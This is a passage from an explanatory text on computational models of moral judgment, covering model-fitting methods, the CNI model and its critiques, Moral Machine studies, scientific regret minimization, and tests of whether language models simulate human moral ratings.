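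Le Pargneux reports that Trujillo and colleagues built a model on this principle and tested it by varying the stakes in stories like the one about the blue house. About a third of participants switched between rule-following and virtual bargaining, as the model assumes. Another third always used virtual bargaining, and the rest always followed the rule. The model accounted for the data better when it included the effect of the stakes, which supports the theory's second prediction, but only for a minority of people.

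Defenders could say that the other two thirds find bargaining unusually easy or unusually hard. That explanation would be ad hoc unless they measured how burdensome each person finds effort in a separate task and used the result to predict who will switch. Time pressure would provide another test. If bargaining takes more effort than following a rule, hurrying the people who switch should make them follow the rule even when the stakes are high.

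## Fitting and comparing models with human responses

A flexible model can match almost any data, so modellers use standard checks to judge how strongly a good match with human answers supports the model.

### From a formula to a fit

A model needs a response rule that converts its internal result into a probability for each possible answer before it can be compared with people's answers. Mikhail's model has no such rule, so one participant's differing answer is enough to contradict it. Many other models use a logistic function with a slope parameter. As the slope becomes shallower, the predicted answers go from almost always matching the model's internal result to being nearly random.

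The modeller then estimates the free parameters. Suppose a model has one parameter, p, the probability that a person accepts a sacrifice, and a participant accepts 4 sacrifices out of 10. The chance of exactly this result is about 25% if p is 0.4 and about 0.5% if p is 0.8. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the values that make the observed answers most probable, which here means p = 0.4. Bayesian estimation also uses information about which values were plausible beforehand, and it produces a range of values with a probability for each.

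Adding a parameter to a model can never worsen its best fit, so researchers make models pay for their parameters. One common measure is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the probability of the observed answers under the best-fitting values. Lower scores are better. With 1,000 observations, an extra parameter improves the score only if it makes the observed answers more than about 32 times as probable.

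A more direct check is to predict answers that were not used to fit the model. In threefold cross-validation, researchers split the data into three parts, fit the model to two of them and predict the third, then repeat this until they have predicted every part. If they hold back random answers, they test whether the model can predict more answers to the same dilemmas. To test whether it can handle new cases, as a hospital robot would need to, they must hold back whole dilemmas.

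Even a model that predicts well can have meaningless parameter values if very different values would predict the same answers. Researchers check for this with a test called parameter recovery, in which they simulate answers using known parameter values, fit the model to those answers and compare the estimates with the known values.

### The CNI model

In 2017, Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues introduced the CNI model in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*. The model separates three influences on people's answers to dilemmas: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

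The model is a processing tree with up to three steps. With probability C, the person decides by consequences, acting if this does more good than harm and otherwise doing nothing. If the person does not decide by consequences, they follow a norm with probability N. If they use neither, they do nothing with probability I and act with probability 1 − I, whatever the dilemma. A value of I above 0.5 indicates a preference for inaction, and a value below it a preference for action.

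To find the probability of acting, one multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends in action, then adds the products. The table shows this calculation for the four kinds of dilemma the model requires, with C = 0.2, N = 0.5 and I = 0.5. The examples simplify a scenario from Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, in which a doctor can make a vaccine only by infecting 100 people, who will die.

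| Kind of dilemma | Example of acting | P(act) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, more good than harm | Infect 100 people to save 500 | C + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) | 0.4 |
| Norm forbids acting, more harm than good | Infect 100 people to save 50 | (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) | 0.2 |
| Norm requires acting, more good than harm | Veto a plan to infect 100 people to save 50 | C + (1−C)N + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) | 0.8 |
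| Norm requires acting, more harm than good | Veto a plan to infect 100 people to save 500 | (1−C)N + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) | 0.6 |

The switch and footbridge cases belong to the first kind. Such dilemmas alone cannot separate the three parameters, because people with quite different parameter values can give the same answers. The three invented people below each accept 40% of traditional sacrifices.

| Person | C | N | I | Forbidden, more good | Forbidden, more harm | Required, more good | Required, more harm |
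|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 1 | any | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Cara | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Cara ignores consequences and norms and leans towards doing nothing. A researcher who used only traditional dilemmas would conclude that she gives utilitarian answers as often as Ben, who always follows either consequences or a norm.

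The model's parameters can be calculated from answers to all four kinds of dilemma. C is the drop in the probability of acting when the consequences of acting change from better to worse than those of not acting. For Ann, this drop is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 when the norm forbids action. The model predicts the same drop when the norm demands action, and Ann's answers match, since 0.8 − 0.6 is also 0.2. Because the model fits four percentages with three parameters, this equality is nearly the only prediction that average answers could contradict, so a good fit to them is modest evidence for the model.

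Estimates for individuals are also rough. If someone with Ann's parameters answered ten dilemmas of each kind, the estimate of C would typically differ from its true value of 0.2 by about 0.14. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer reduce this problem with hierarchical estimation, which uses the whole group's answers to make each person's estimate more stable.

### Cognitive load, involvement and mood

*Brains, trains, and ethical claims* (Dale and Gawronski, 2022) uses the dual-process hypothesis to predict how the parameters should change. A distracting second task should lower C if C reflects controlled reasoning, and greater personal involvement should raise N if N reflects automatic emotion.

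Both manipulations made people less willing to accept traditional sacrifices, as earlier studies had found. But the parameters did not change as predicted.

| Manipulation | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Second mental task | C falls | I rises, C stays the same |
| Greater personal involvement | N rises | I rises, N falls |

People under cognitive load were more reluctant to act but gave consequences just as much weight. The older finding looked like a loss of utilitarian reasoning only because the utilitarian answer in a traditional dilemma is always to act.

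A defender of the dual-process hypothesis could say that I, not N, measures the emotional reaction to causing harm. Involvement should then raise I, as it did, and load might raise it by making emotions harder to suppress. Dale and Gawronski respond with an experiment on mood, in which happiness lowered N and left I unchanged. An earlier explanation of such mood effects was that happiness weakens the negative emotional reaction to causing harm. On the defender's account, happiness should therefore have lowered I. To explain all the results, the defender would have to link emotion to I in one experiment and to N in another.

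Greene has used the hypothesis to argue that people facing unfamiliar moral problems should trust their utilitarian judgments more than their deontological ones, because the utilitarian ones come from reasoning. If utilitarian judgments do not come from reasoning, his argument loses a premise.

The results do not refute every dual-process theory. Dale and Gawronski stress that the CNI model describes patterns of answers, not the mental processes behind them, so each test needs an assumption about which process a parameter reflects. Also, the 2017 experiments of Gawronski and colleagues varied involvement by changing how the question was framed, a much milder change than replacing a switch with a push.

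Later evidence has nevertheless pointed the same way. PsyPost reports a study by Ng, Luke and Gawronski in which thinking about reasons for a choice made people more sensitive to norms, though the researchers did not control which reasons people thought about. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer found that people who spent longer on the task had higher values of C, N and I, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people give norm-based answers quickly. Carelessness could explain part of this result, because someone who rushes and answers at random has C and N values of zero.

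The model also changed the explanation for why people with more psychopathic traits give more utilitarian answers in traditional dilemmas. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer found that these people scored lower on all three parameters, with correlations of −0.44 for C, −0.67 for N and −0.70 for I. Lower scores on all three are compatible with more utilitarian answers. For example, someone with C = 0.1, N = 0.2 and I = 0.4 accepts 53% of traditional sacrifices, compared with Ann's 40%, despite caring less about consequences than she does.

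Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf (2021), in *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?*, used the model to examine earlier reports that people give more utilitarian answers in a foreign language. Their two preregistered studies produced inconsistent results.

### Baron and Goodwin's objections

The most sustained criticism comes from Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*. They argue that a preference for inaction is not separate from deontology. "First, do no harm" is a deontological rule, and anyone who applies it consistently to dilemmas in which every option does harm will seem biased against action. In their view, this bias helps explain deontological answers rather than being an alternative to them.

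Baron and Goodwin's other main objection concerns the dilemmas in which a norm requires action. In the standard transplant dilemma, a surgeon can kill a patient to give his organs to others. In the reversed version, the surgeon can stop a colleague from doing so. They argue that the norm against killing is much stronger than the norm in favour of stopping a killer. Intervening also has its own possible consequences, such as offending the colleague, provoking retaliation or undermining lines of authority.

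If N differs between norms that forbid action and norms that require it, the CNI model's estimate of I can be badly wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that people have no preference for inaction, so I is 0.5, and C is 0.2, but N is 0.7 when the norm forbids action and 0.3 when it requires action. Their probabilities of acting in the four kinds of dilemma are then 0.32, 0.12, 0.72 and 0.52. The CNI model fits these numbers perfectly with C = 0.2, N = 0.5 and I = 0.7. This estimate of I indicates a strong preference for inaction that does not exist, and the model's fit does not reveal the error.

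Participants may also disagree with the researchers about what a norm requires. One dilemma asks whether to approve a ransom that would save a journalist from beheading but buy weapons for guerrillas. The researchers seem to treat the norm as requiring payment, but a participant might think the norm is never to pay.

In a 2021 article with the same main title, Baron and Goodwin add that the design depends on "perverse" answers, which go against both norms and consequences. Ann, for example, acts in 20% of the dilemmas where both favour inaction, and fails to act in 20% of those where both favour action. In the equations, her I is the second percentage divided by the sum of the two, or 0.5. If she never gave a perverse answer, her I would be undefined. Baron and Goodwin suspect that many perverse answers come from ambiguous stories, so a trait such as psychopathy might affect how people read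 the stories rather than how much they care about norms or consequences.

They also question the order of the steps. If norms came before consequences in the tree, the model would still fit Ann's answers perfectly, but C would be 0.33 instead of 0.2, and N would be 0.4 instead of 0.5. The order is therefore a convention that average answers cannot test, and it changes the estimates of C and N.

Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) defended the model in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer judge that this reply answered the objections about order and interpretation but not others. Dale and Gawronski point to evidence that each parameter helps predict answers to traditional dilemmas even after controlling for the other two. This supports measuring the I parameter separately, but whether to call it deontological depends partly on how that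 term is defined.

### Testing the invariance assumption

Baron and Goodwin's objection about unequal norms challenges an invariance assumption in the CNI model. The model assumes that N is the same whether a norm forbids or requires action, and that C is the same in all four kinds of dilemma. Four percentages are too few to test this, because the test would require estimating more parameters.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer got more information by letting participants skip a dilemma when they were undecided. In their first experiment, 486 people each judged 40 dilemmas. One version of the model kept C and N constant and added a parameter, S, for skipping. The other had eight parameters, including two values of N and four of C. The researchers compared the two using a measure that estimates how well a model would predict answers left out of the fitting. Lower scores are better, and the larger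 model scored 9,605 against 9,764 for the smaller one, despite the penalty for its extra flexibility.

So the assumption failed, but not in the way Baron and Goodwin had expected. N was higher by about 0.16 when the norm required action. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer suggest that merely mentioning a veto may hint that the plan is wrong. If only N differed, the original model would underestimate the preference for inaction. But C also varied, and was close to zero when the norm required a veto that would do more harm than good. To follow consequences in that case, participants had to say that it was unacceptable to stop the plan, and this double negative may have confused them.

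A second experiment, with 1,040 people, tested whether S measures indecision. The researchers told some participants that at most 10% of answers are usually skips, and others that at least 25% are. Skips made up 4% of answers in the first group and 13% in the second. The instruction changed S and had no detectable effect on the other parameters, which is good evidence that S measures something distinct. The eight-parameter model again predicted best. It reproduced the average answers but not the full variation between people.

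For these data, the simpler and larger models supported much the same conclusions about averages, psychopathy and gender. This is reassuring for earlier studies, but their results might not hold up under the same test. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer recommend that researchers include the skip option and use the larger model.

In the original CNI tree, consequences always override norms when both could apply, so the model leaves no room for feeling torn. The Conflict model in *Norm conflicts and morality* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026) adds a step for dilemmas in which norms and consequences disagree. A person may notice the conflict and then either skip the dilemma or resolve it, favouring consequences with probability C/(C + N). For Ann, this is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer found that people experience more conflict in some kinds of dilemma than in others, which the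 CNI model cannot represent.

They also rewrote the scenarios to meet Baron and Goodwin's objections. The participant can now overturn a plan made by an assistant who thought the participant wanted it, so overturning it defies nobody's authority.

The CNI model remains in wide use, and Gawronski and Ng review its findings, its critics and the alternatives in *Beyond Trolleyology*. The disputed assumptions affect the exact values of N and I, but not the model's central lesson that a traditional dilemma mixes several influences.

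### Predicting the time as well as the choice

Unlike the CNI model, Cohen and Quinlan's model predicts how long a judgment takes as well as the judgment itself, so it can be wrong in more ways. It belongs to Psychological Value Theory, which treats moral judgments as ordinary choices between things that people value to different degrees.

The researchers measure these values separately from the dilemmas. In an earlier study, participants rated the personal value of many people, animals and objects relative to a chimpanzee, which was assigned a value of 1,000. Ratings of the same item vary, so each item has a distribution of values. The more the distributions of two items overlap, the harder it should be to choose between them.

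The model represents the choice as a random walk between two boundaries, one for acting and one for doing nothing. At each step, it draws a value at random for the person who will die by default and another for the bystander whose death would save that person. The walk then moves one step towards saving the person with the higher value. The boundary it reaches determines the choice, and the number of steps predicts the response time.

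In a simplified version, each boundary is three steps from the middle. The table shows how the walk behaves.

| Chance that a step favours acting | Starting point | Chance of acting | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Middle | 99.9% | 3.7 |
| 0.6 | Middle | 77% | 8.1 |
| 0.6 | One step closer to doing nothing | 61% | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | Middle | 50% | 9.0 |

The last two rows show two ways to model a reluctance to act. The walk can start closer to doing nothing, or each comparison can require stronger evidence in favour of acting, which here lowers the chance of a favourable step from 0.6 to 0.5. Response times help to distinguish the two. In this simplified walk, decisions to do nothing are faster than decisions to act when the start is shifted, but equally fast when the comparison is stricter.

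Cohen and Quinlan explain the reluctance by how bad two possible errors seem. A miss is failing to save the more valued person, and a false alarm is sacrificing a more valued bystander. If false alarms seem worse, people should demand more evidence before acting. Cohen and Quinlan tested this in three experiments with students, using 23 kinds of people in randomly chosen pairs. The more valued person was the one in danger about half the time, so an unbiased participant would act in about half the dilemmas.

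| Experiment | Participants analysed | What happens in the stories | Chose to act | Variation explained | Variation explained in held-back data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | Acting kills the bystander, sometimes by strangling | 38% | 89% | 82% |
| 2 | 62 | As before, but doing nothing means death by torture | 44% | 83% | 74% |
| 3 | 86 | As in 2, but with a humane injection in place of strangling | 48% | 88% | 80% |

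Torture should encourage action because it makes a miss worse, and a humane injection should do so because it makes a false alarm less bad. Both had the predicted effect. In the first experiment, a model without bias explained only 52% of the variation and had a BIC of 414, compared with 131 for the best model. The best model included a stricter comparison in every dilemma, and a still stricter one when participants had to do the killing themselves.

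These are impressive fits for a model whose main input comes from separate ratings. However, the held-back data were random thirds of the same experiments, so they did not test the model on new kinds of dilemma. One parameter of the best model lets people decide on less evidence when they do the killing, and Cohen and Quinlan added it after seeing a mismatch in the response times. They also excluded 12 people across the three experiments for choosing the more valued person no more often than chance. Because the theory defines choosing the more valued person as correct, this rule removed some of the people who fitted the theory worst.

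The experiments are less decisive against the dual-process hypothesis than Cohen and Quinlan suggest. Cohen and Quinlan argue that giving an injection involves personal force, as pushing a man does, yet made people more willing to act. But strangling, a much clearer case of personal force, had no detectable effect in the first two experiments. They therefore never reproduced the footbridge effect they set out to explain. Researchers also cannot tell from the model whether people demanded more evidence or valued the bystander more. Cohen and Quinlan acknowledge this, but prefer the first explanation because studies of other decisions show that the consequences of errors affect how much evidence people demand.

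### One model for choices, blame and character

Most of the models so far describe how people judge invented acts. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) uses one framework for people's own decisions, their judgments of others and their inferences about character. The framework is based on harm aversion, a distaste for harming others.

In the decision task, participants choose between a smaller sum of money and a larger sum that comes with more electric shocks, either for themselves or for a stranger. The value of the more harmful option is:

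V = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

The parameter κ is the person's harm aversion, between 0 and 1. A logistic response rule with slope β gives the probability of choosing the harmful option. Suppose that option offers 10 extra units of money for 5 extra shocks, and β is 0.5. If κ is 0.6, V is 4 − 3 = 1 and the probability is 62%. If κ is 0.7, V is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 and the probability falls to 44%.

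In several studies, average harm aversion was higher for shocks to a stranger than for shocks to oneself. People demanded more money to hurt someone else than to be hurt.

In the judgment task, participants rated how blameworthy other people's choices were. Blame rose with the number of shocks and fell with the profit, so the two quantities again had opposite effects. Participants who were more averse to hurting others in their own decisions also gave more weight to harm when they blamed others. This links decisions to judgments, but more loosely than the phrase "one model" suggests, because the blame formula is a separate regression. It has nine coefficients and takes each person's κ from the decision task as an input.

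Decisions and inferences about character are more closely linked. Participants predicted the choices of two strangers, one of whom demanded more than five times as much money per shock as the other. The model assumes that people make these predictions using the equation for decisions, but replace κ with their current belief about the stranger's harm aversion. After each choice, they adjust this belief in proportion to the prediction error and their uncertainty. The model explained 87% of the variance in predictions in laboratory studies and 76% online. It also outperformed a simpler learning model, similar to Cushman's update rule, in which the learning rate does not depend on uncertainty.

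The fitted beliefs, unlike the predictions alone, showed that people were less certain about the worse stranger's character and changed their minds about that stranger more readily. Yu and colleagues suggest that this may make forgiveness easier. When participants instead predicted how many basketball points skilled and unskilled players would score, they were equally certain about both.

A common scale also lets researchers measure conflict between what people do and what they condemn. Yu and colleagues propose defining one kind of hypocrisy as the gap between the smallest profit for which a person would harm someone and the smallest profit for which they judge that harm acceptable. Someone who would shock a stranger for as little as £1 but thinks it wrong to do so for less than £3 would have a gap of £2.

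## Revising a model with millions of judgments

Most of the experiments described so far had at most a few thousand participants. That is enough to test whether a suspected feature influences judgments, but finding features nobody has thought of takes far more data. The largest collection of judgments comes from the Moral Machine, the website that also supplied the trolley answers from 42 countries. Researchers have built several models on its main data set, and one team used it to find and correct a model's mistakes step by step.

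### The Moral Machine

In the main part of the site, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the user decides whether it stays in its lane or swerves. Either choice kills one group of up to five characters and spares another. The 20 possible characters include a girl, an old man, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports nearly 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

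Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the site draws the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities, with two for each of six contrasts: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The site also randomly varies whether the car must swerve to save a group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This lets researchers estimate the effect of one factor while averaging over the others. For example, users were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

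The other two strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Users only slightly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and staying in the lane over swerving. Almost 500,000 users also answered questions about themselves. Their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion changed the strength of some preferences slightly but never reversed one.

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in an Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Users in a Southern cluster, made up mainly of Latin American countries, cared less about sparing humans over pets and more about sparing women and fit people.

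The sample is huge but not representative, because people chose to visit the site. Awad and colleagues think it resembles the internet-connected, technically minded public interested in driverless cars. The scenarios are also unrealistic, because it is always certain who is a doctor and who will die, and none of the characters is related to the user.

### What a forced choice can hide

A more basic problem is that users cannot say that a characteristic should make no difference. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save women. When another group could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% chose that option.

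In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine researchers pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing someone, while the third referred only to treating lives equally. Bigman and Gray had reworded the third option in a second study. Support for equal treatment then fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but it was still 92.6% for gender.

The Moral Machine researchers also had unpublished data from about 585,000 users who had set sliders to show how much each factor should matter. A slider in the middle meant equal treatment. Most users still favoured the young. On social status, the most common setting was equal treatment, even though the same users' earlier choices had favoured high-status characters. The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier choices, which may have biased the answers towards those choices.

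A model fitted to the main data therefore predicts people's choices when they are forced to choose. It could predict their choices between an executive and a homeless person quite accurately and still misrepresent how they want cars to behave.

### Learning a person's values from a few answers

One session gives only 13 answers per person, too few to estimate a separate value for each of 20 characters. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, dealt with this in two ways.

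First, they reduced the characters to more abstract features. Their model starts with 24 numbers for each outcome, such as how many old men survive and how many of the survivors were crossing on a red light. A table of ones and zeros converts these into 18 features, such as "old", "female" and "doctor". The value of an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight for how much the user cares about it. A logistic function converts the difference in value between the two outcomes into the probability of each choice. If a user gives "female" a weight of 0.3 and "doctor" a weight of 0.5, a female doctor is worth 0.8 more than an ordinary man, and the model gives a probability of 0.69 that the user will save her instead of him. The weight for "doctor" also applies to male doctors, so an answer about one character provides information about others.

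Second, they used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the weights of individuals and of their group together:

individual's weights ~ Normal(group's average weights, Σ)

The symbol ~ means "drawn from", and Σ records how much members of the group differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. In an invented example, the group's average weight for "young" is 1.0, with a variance of 0.25 between people. One user's eight answers, taken alone, suggest a weight of −0.2, but so few answers leave an error variance of 0.75. The model gives each figure influence in inverse proportion to its variance, so the group counts for three quarters and the individual for one quarter:

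0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × (−0.2) = 0.70

After 80 answers, the error variance would be about 0.075 and the estimate would fall to about 0.08, so with enough evidence an unusual person's answers can outweigh the group's values. Σ speeds up learning further. If people who value babies highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, a choice about a baby changes the estimates for both.

Kim and colleagues fitted the model to users' first eight answers and predicted their other five, with samples of 4 to 128 users. They compared it with three simpler versions: one without the abstract features, one with the features but the same weights for everyone, and one that estimated each person's weights without using anyone else's answers. The full model kept improving as the sample grew, but the last version could not benefit from more users.

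The model's predictions were also related to response times, which had not been used to fit it. Among 1,727 American users, decisions took longer when the predicted chance of swerving was close to 50%. Cohen and Quinlan's random walk predicts the same pattern.

All of these comparisons use the same basic formula, which adds up features. In *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) simulated populations of Moral Machine users and found that neural networks predicted their decisions better than the Bayesian model when the simulated users did not follow the Bayesian model's assumptions. Real people may not follow those assumptions either, but a neural network's better predictions do not show which assumption is wrong.

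### Scientific regret minimization

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, developed a way to find out. They took about 15 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians and began with a simple model:

value of a side = sum of its characters' values + sum of the principles that apply to it

Each character has a fixed value, which the researchers call the utilitarian part of the model. The deontological part has two principles: one penalizes a side if the car must swerve to save it, and the other penalizes a side if the people on it are crossing illegally. As in Kim's model, a logistic function converts the difference between the two sides' totals into the probability of saving each side. This hybrid model has 22 parameters.

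They also trained a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters on the same information. The hybrid model predicted better in small samples, but the network did better in large ones, so it must have been using regularities that the hybrid model did not capture.

The usual ways of finding such regularities work badly with so much data. Nearly every feature has a statistically significant effect, as one would expect from Meehl's argument, and penalties for extra parameters are negligible compared with the improvement in fit. The Moral Machine's basic variables also form more than 11,000 possible three-way combinations.

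A modeller could instead look for the dilemmas in which people's answers differ most from the model's predictions. But suppose that 70% of people would save the left side, and 100 people judge the dilemma. The observed percentage will typically be off by about 4.6 points. Among tens of thousands of such dilemmas, dozens will be off by 15 points or more, and these flukes will crowd the top of any list of the model's errors. In mathematical terms:

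average squared gap between data and model = average true squared gap + σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. If the modeller compares the simple model with the neural network instead of the data, terms that depend on the network's errors replace the noise term. These terms shrink as the data set grows, because the network combines information from many similar dilemmas. Once they are smaller than σ², the network is better than the data for finding the simple model's errors. Agrawal and colleagues call the method scientific regret minimization because it focuses on errors that a better model could have avoided.

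The hybrid model's prediction was furthest from the data in a dilemma where a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and can swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the people. The hybrid model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants chose to kill the people, so both models were probably right. Agrawal and colleagues treat the 99.4% figure as noise. A recording error or a user who repeated the same answer seems more likely, because chance could hardly produce this result in 649 independent answers. The network gives some protection against such faults as well as ordinary sampling error.

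### Adding principles

The largest gaps between the hybrid model and the network revealed a real mistake. An earlier version of the study, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), gives an example from a slightly different subset of the data. A car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and can swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. 78% of participants saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the simple model predicted 41%.

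An example with invented weights illustrates the error. Suppose the woman is worth 1.2 more than the cat, but crossing illegally subtracts 1.0 and the need to swerve subtracts another 0.5. The total is −0.3, which the logistic function converts to a 43% chance of her being saved. Raising the value of every human would fix this case but would also change predictions for dilemmas with different numbers of people on each side. Agrawal and colleagues instead added a principle that applies only when the choice is between humans and animals. If its weight is 1.7, the total rises to 1.4 and the prediction to 80%.

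Agrawal and colleagues found a similar problem in choices between young and old people. Both contrasts were among the six that the designers of the Moral Machine had built into the dilemmas, so the researchers added principles for all six. They refitted the model, compared it with the network again and repeated the process. In the second round, they added contrasts such as pregnant women or doctors against other people. In the third and fourth, they added combinations, such as a choice between humans and animals in which the humans are crossing illegally.

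To test the models, they held back about a fifth of the dilemmas. The table gives accuracy and the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model gave the left side a higher probability for a randomly chosen decision to save the left side than for a randomly chosen decision to save the right.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological principles only | 63.0% | 0.631 |
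| Character values only | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Hybrid of both | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| Round 1: the six contrasts | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| Round 2: more contrasts | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| Round 3: two-way combinations | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| Round 4: three-way combinations | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |
| Percentages observed for each dilemma | 80.4% | 0.890 |

The four rounds eliminated the gap in accuracy, and every feature of the final model has a name and a weight that a reader can inspect. But the gap had been only 1.2 percentage points. Before using the new method, the researchers had improved accuracy by 3.7 points by combining values with principles.

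The last row shows how well one could predict people's answers by looking up the majority's choice in each dilemma. This ceiling is somewhat too high because the lookup uses the same answers it predicts. For example, it is always right about a dilemma that only one person judged. The ceiling applies only to models that make the same prediction for everyone. A model with individual weights, like Kim's, could in principle exceed it by predicting who will disagree with the majority.

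### Three new findings

The researchers also used the gaps to find effects they could test separately. They recruited 2,086 people online for three preregistered experiments, recording their predictions before collecting the data.

The first effect, which Agrawal and colleagues call criminal dehumanization, is that participants did not fully extend the principle of saving humans over animals to criminals. Participants chose whether to save a dog or a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. The researchers varied which side the car was heading for and whether the human was crossing legally. In all 18 comparisons between the criminal and another human, participants saved the criminal less often, by between 11% and 28%.

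The second, age of responsibility, concerns children who cross illegally. Suppose people must choose between a girl and an old woman, and then another adult woman joins each side. In a model that adds up values, the two newcomers cancel out, so the choice should not change. In the Moral Machine data, it did change when the girl's side was crossing illegally. Participants penalised a child accompanied by an adult more than a child alone. The effect was predicted in four of the experiment's 12 comparisons and appeared in three of them. Seven of the other eight showed no significant difference, as predicted.

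Agrawal and colleagues compare this to the legal idea that young children may not understand that they are doing wrong. But participants might have been more reluctant to punish children, whatever the children knew. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by telling participants whether the child understood the traffic signal.

The third effect, asymmetric responsibility, appeared when there was no signal to show whether someone was crossing legally. If the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, participants treated the crossing as roughly halfway between legal and illegal. If it was heading for a man or an overweight person, they treated the crossing more like an illegal one. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that participants gave the benefit of the doubt to people they already wanted to save. All eight predictions in the experiment were correct, four that there would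 be a difference and four that there would be none.

However, the logistic function can produce part of this pattern by itself. Suppose the man's side is worth 0.5 more than the other side if he is crossing legally, 2.5 less if he is crossing illegally, and 1 less, halfway between those values, if there is no signal. His chances of survival are then 62%, 8% and 27%. The average of the first two is 35%, so the missing signal seems to count against him even though the model contains no biased reasoning. Agrawal and colleagues first found the effect by examining the errors of a model that already used this function, which suggests that the function does not fully explain it. But their experiment compared percentages directly, so it could not distinguish between the two explanations.

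The experiments show that the three effects are not accidents of one data set. The effects may still be limited to this kind of dilemma, because participants again had to choose whom a car should kill. Many of those who saved a dog instead of a criminal might have objected to a car that identified criminals at all.

### Do the new features explain anything?

A principle that favours humans over animals predicts choices but hardly explains them, because it restates the finding that people save humans in such cases and gives that finding a weight. The first round also partly recovered the survey's design. The designers had built the six contrasts into the survey, and participants may have noticed that the two groups differed mainly in age or sex.

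Age of responsibility comes closer to an explanation. If people excuse children because children do not understand what they are doing, they should also excuse an adult tourist who misreads a foreign signal. This prediction concerns a case outside the Moral Machine and could prove wrong. The model's feature does not cover tourists, so the explanation comes from the hypothesis that the researchers attached to it.

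Agrawal and colleagues regard this human step as a strength because it connects a new feature to earlier psychology and helps keep out spurious ones. They mention a study in which neural networks for reading medical images had learned to rely on information specific to particular hospitals, which a researcher inspecting the model's features might have noticed. The drawback is that two researchers could examine the same list of gaps and name different principles, both of which would improve the predictions.

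The method also depends on two initial choices, because it can reveal only what the network has learned and it assumes that the simple model has the right general form. Agrawal and colleagues accept that adding up values and principles may be the wrong form, in which case the growing list of exceptions in later rounds could result from that mistake.

### Automating the loop

Scientific regret minimization needs a large data set to train the network and a person to interpret the gaps. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) replaced both with language models. They used Centaur, a language model already fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, instead of training a new network. Their program finds choices that Centaur predicts better than the simple model does, then gives these choices and the simple model's code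 to a second language model, Qwen3, which rewrites the code. The program fits the new version to the data and repeats the process.

Binz and colleagues tested the program on people's choices between two products, each with approvals or rejections from four experts of differing reliability. Within five rounds, the rewritten models came close to Centaur on a score that penalises extra parameters, and the best one slightly surpassed it. Many gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, which is an easy strategy to understand. But the score penalises only a model's free parameters, not the number of versions tried, so a test on held-back choices would be more convincing. The study also included no moral judgments.

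Whether Centaur could guide the revision of a moral model is uncertain. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research and changed a few words in each to alter the meaning while keeping the text similar. In one, a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". The researchers had 374 people rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four language models rate both.

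| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1, on which Centaur is based | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
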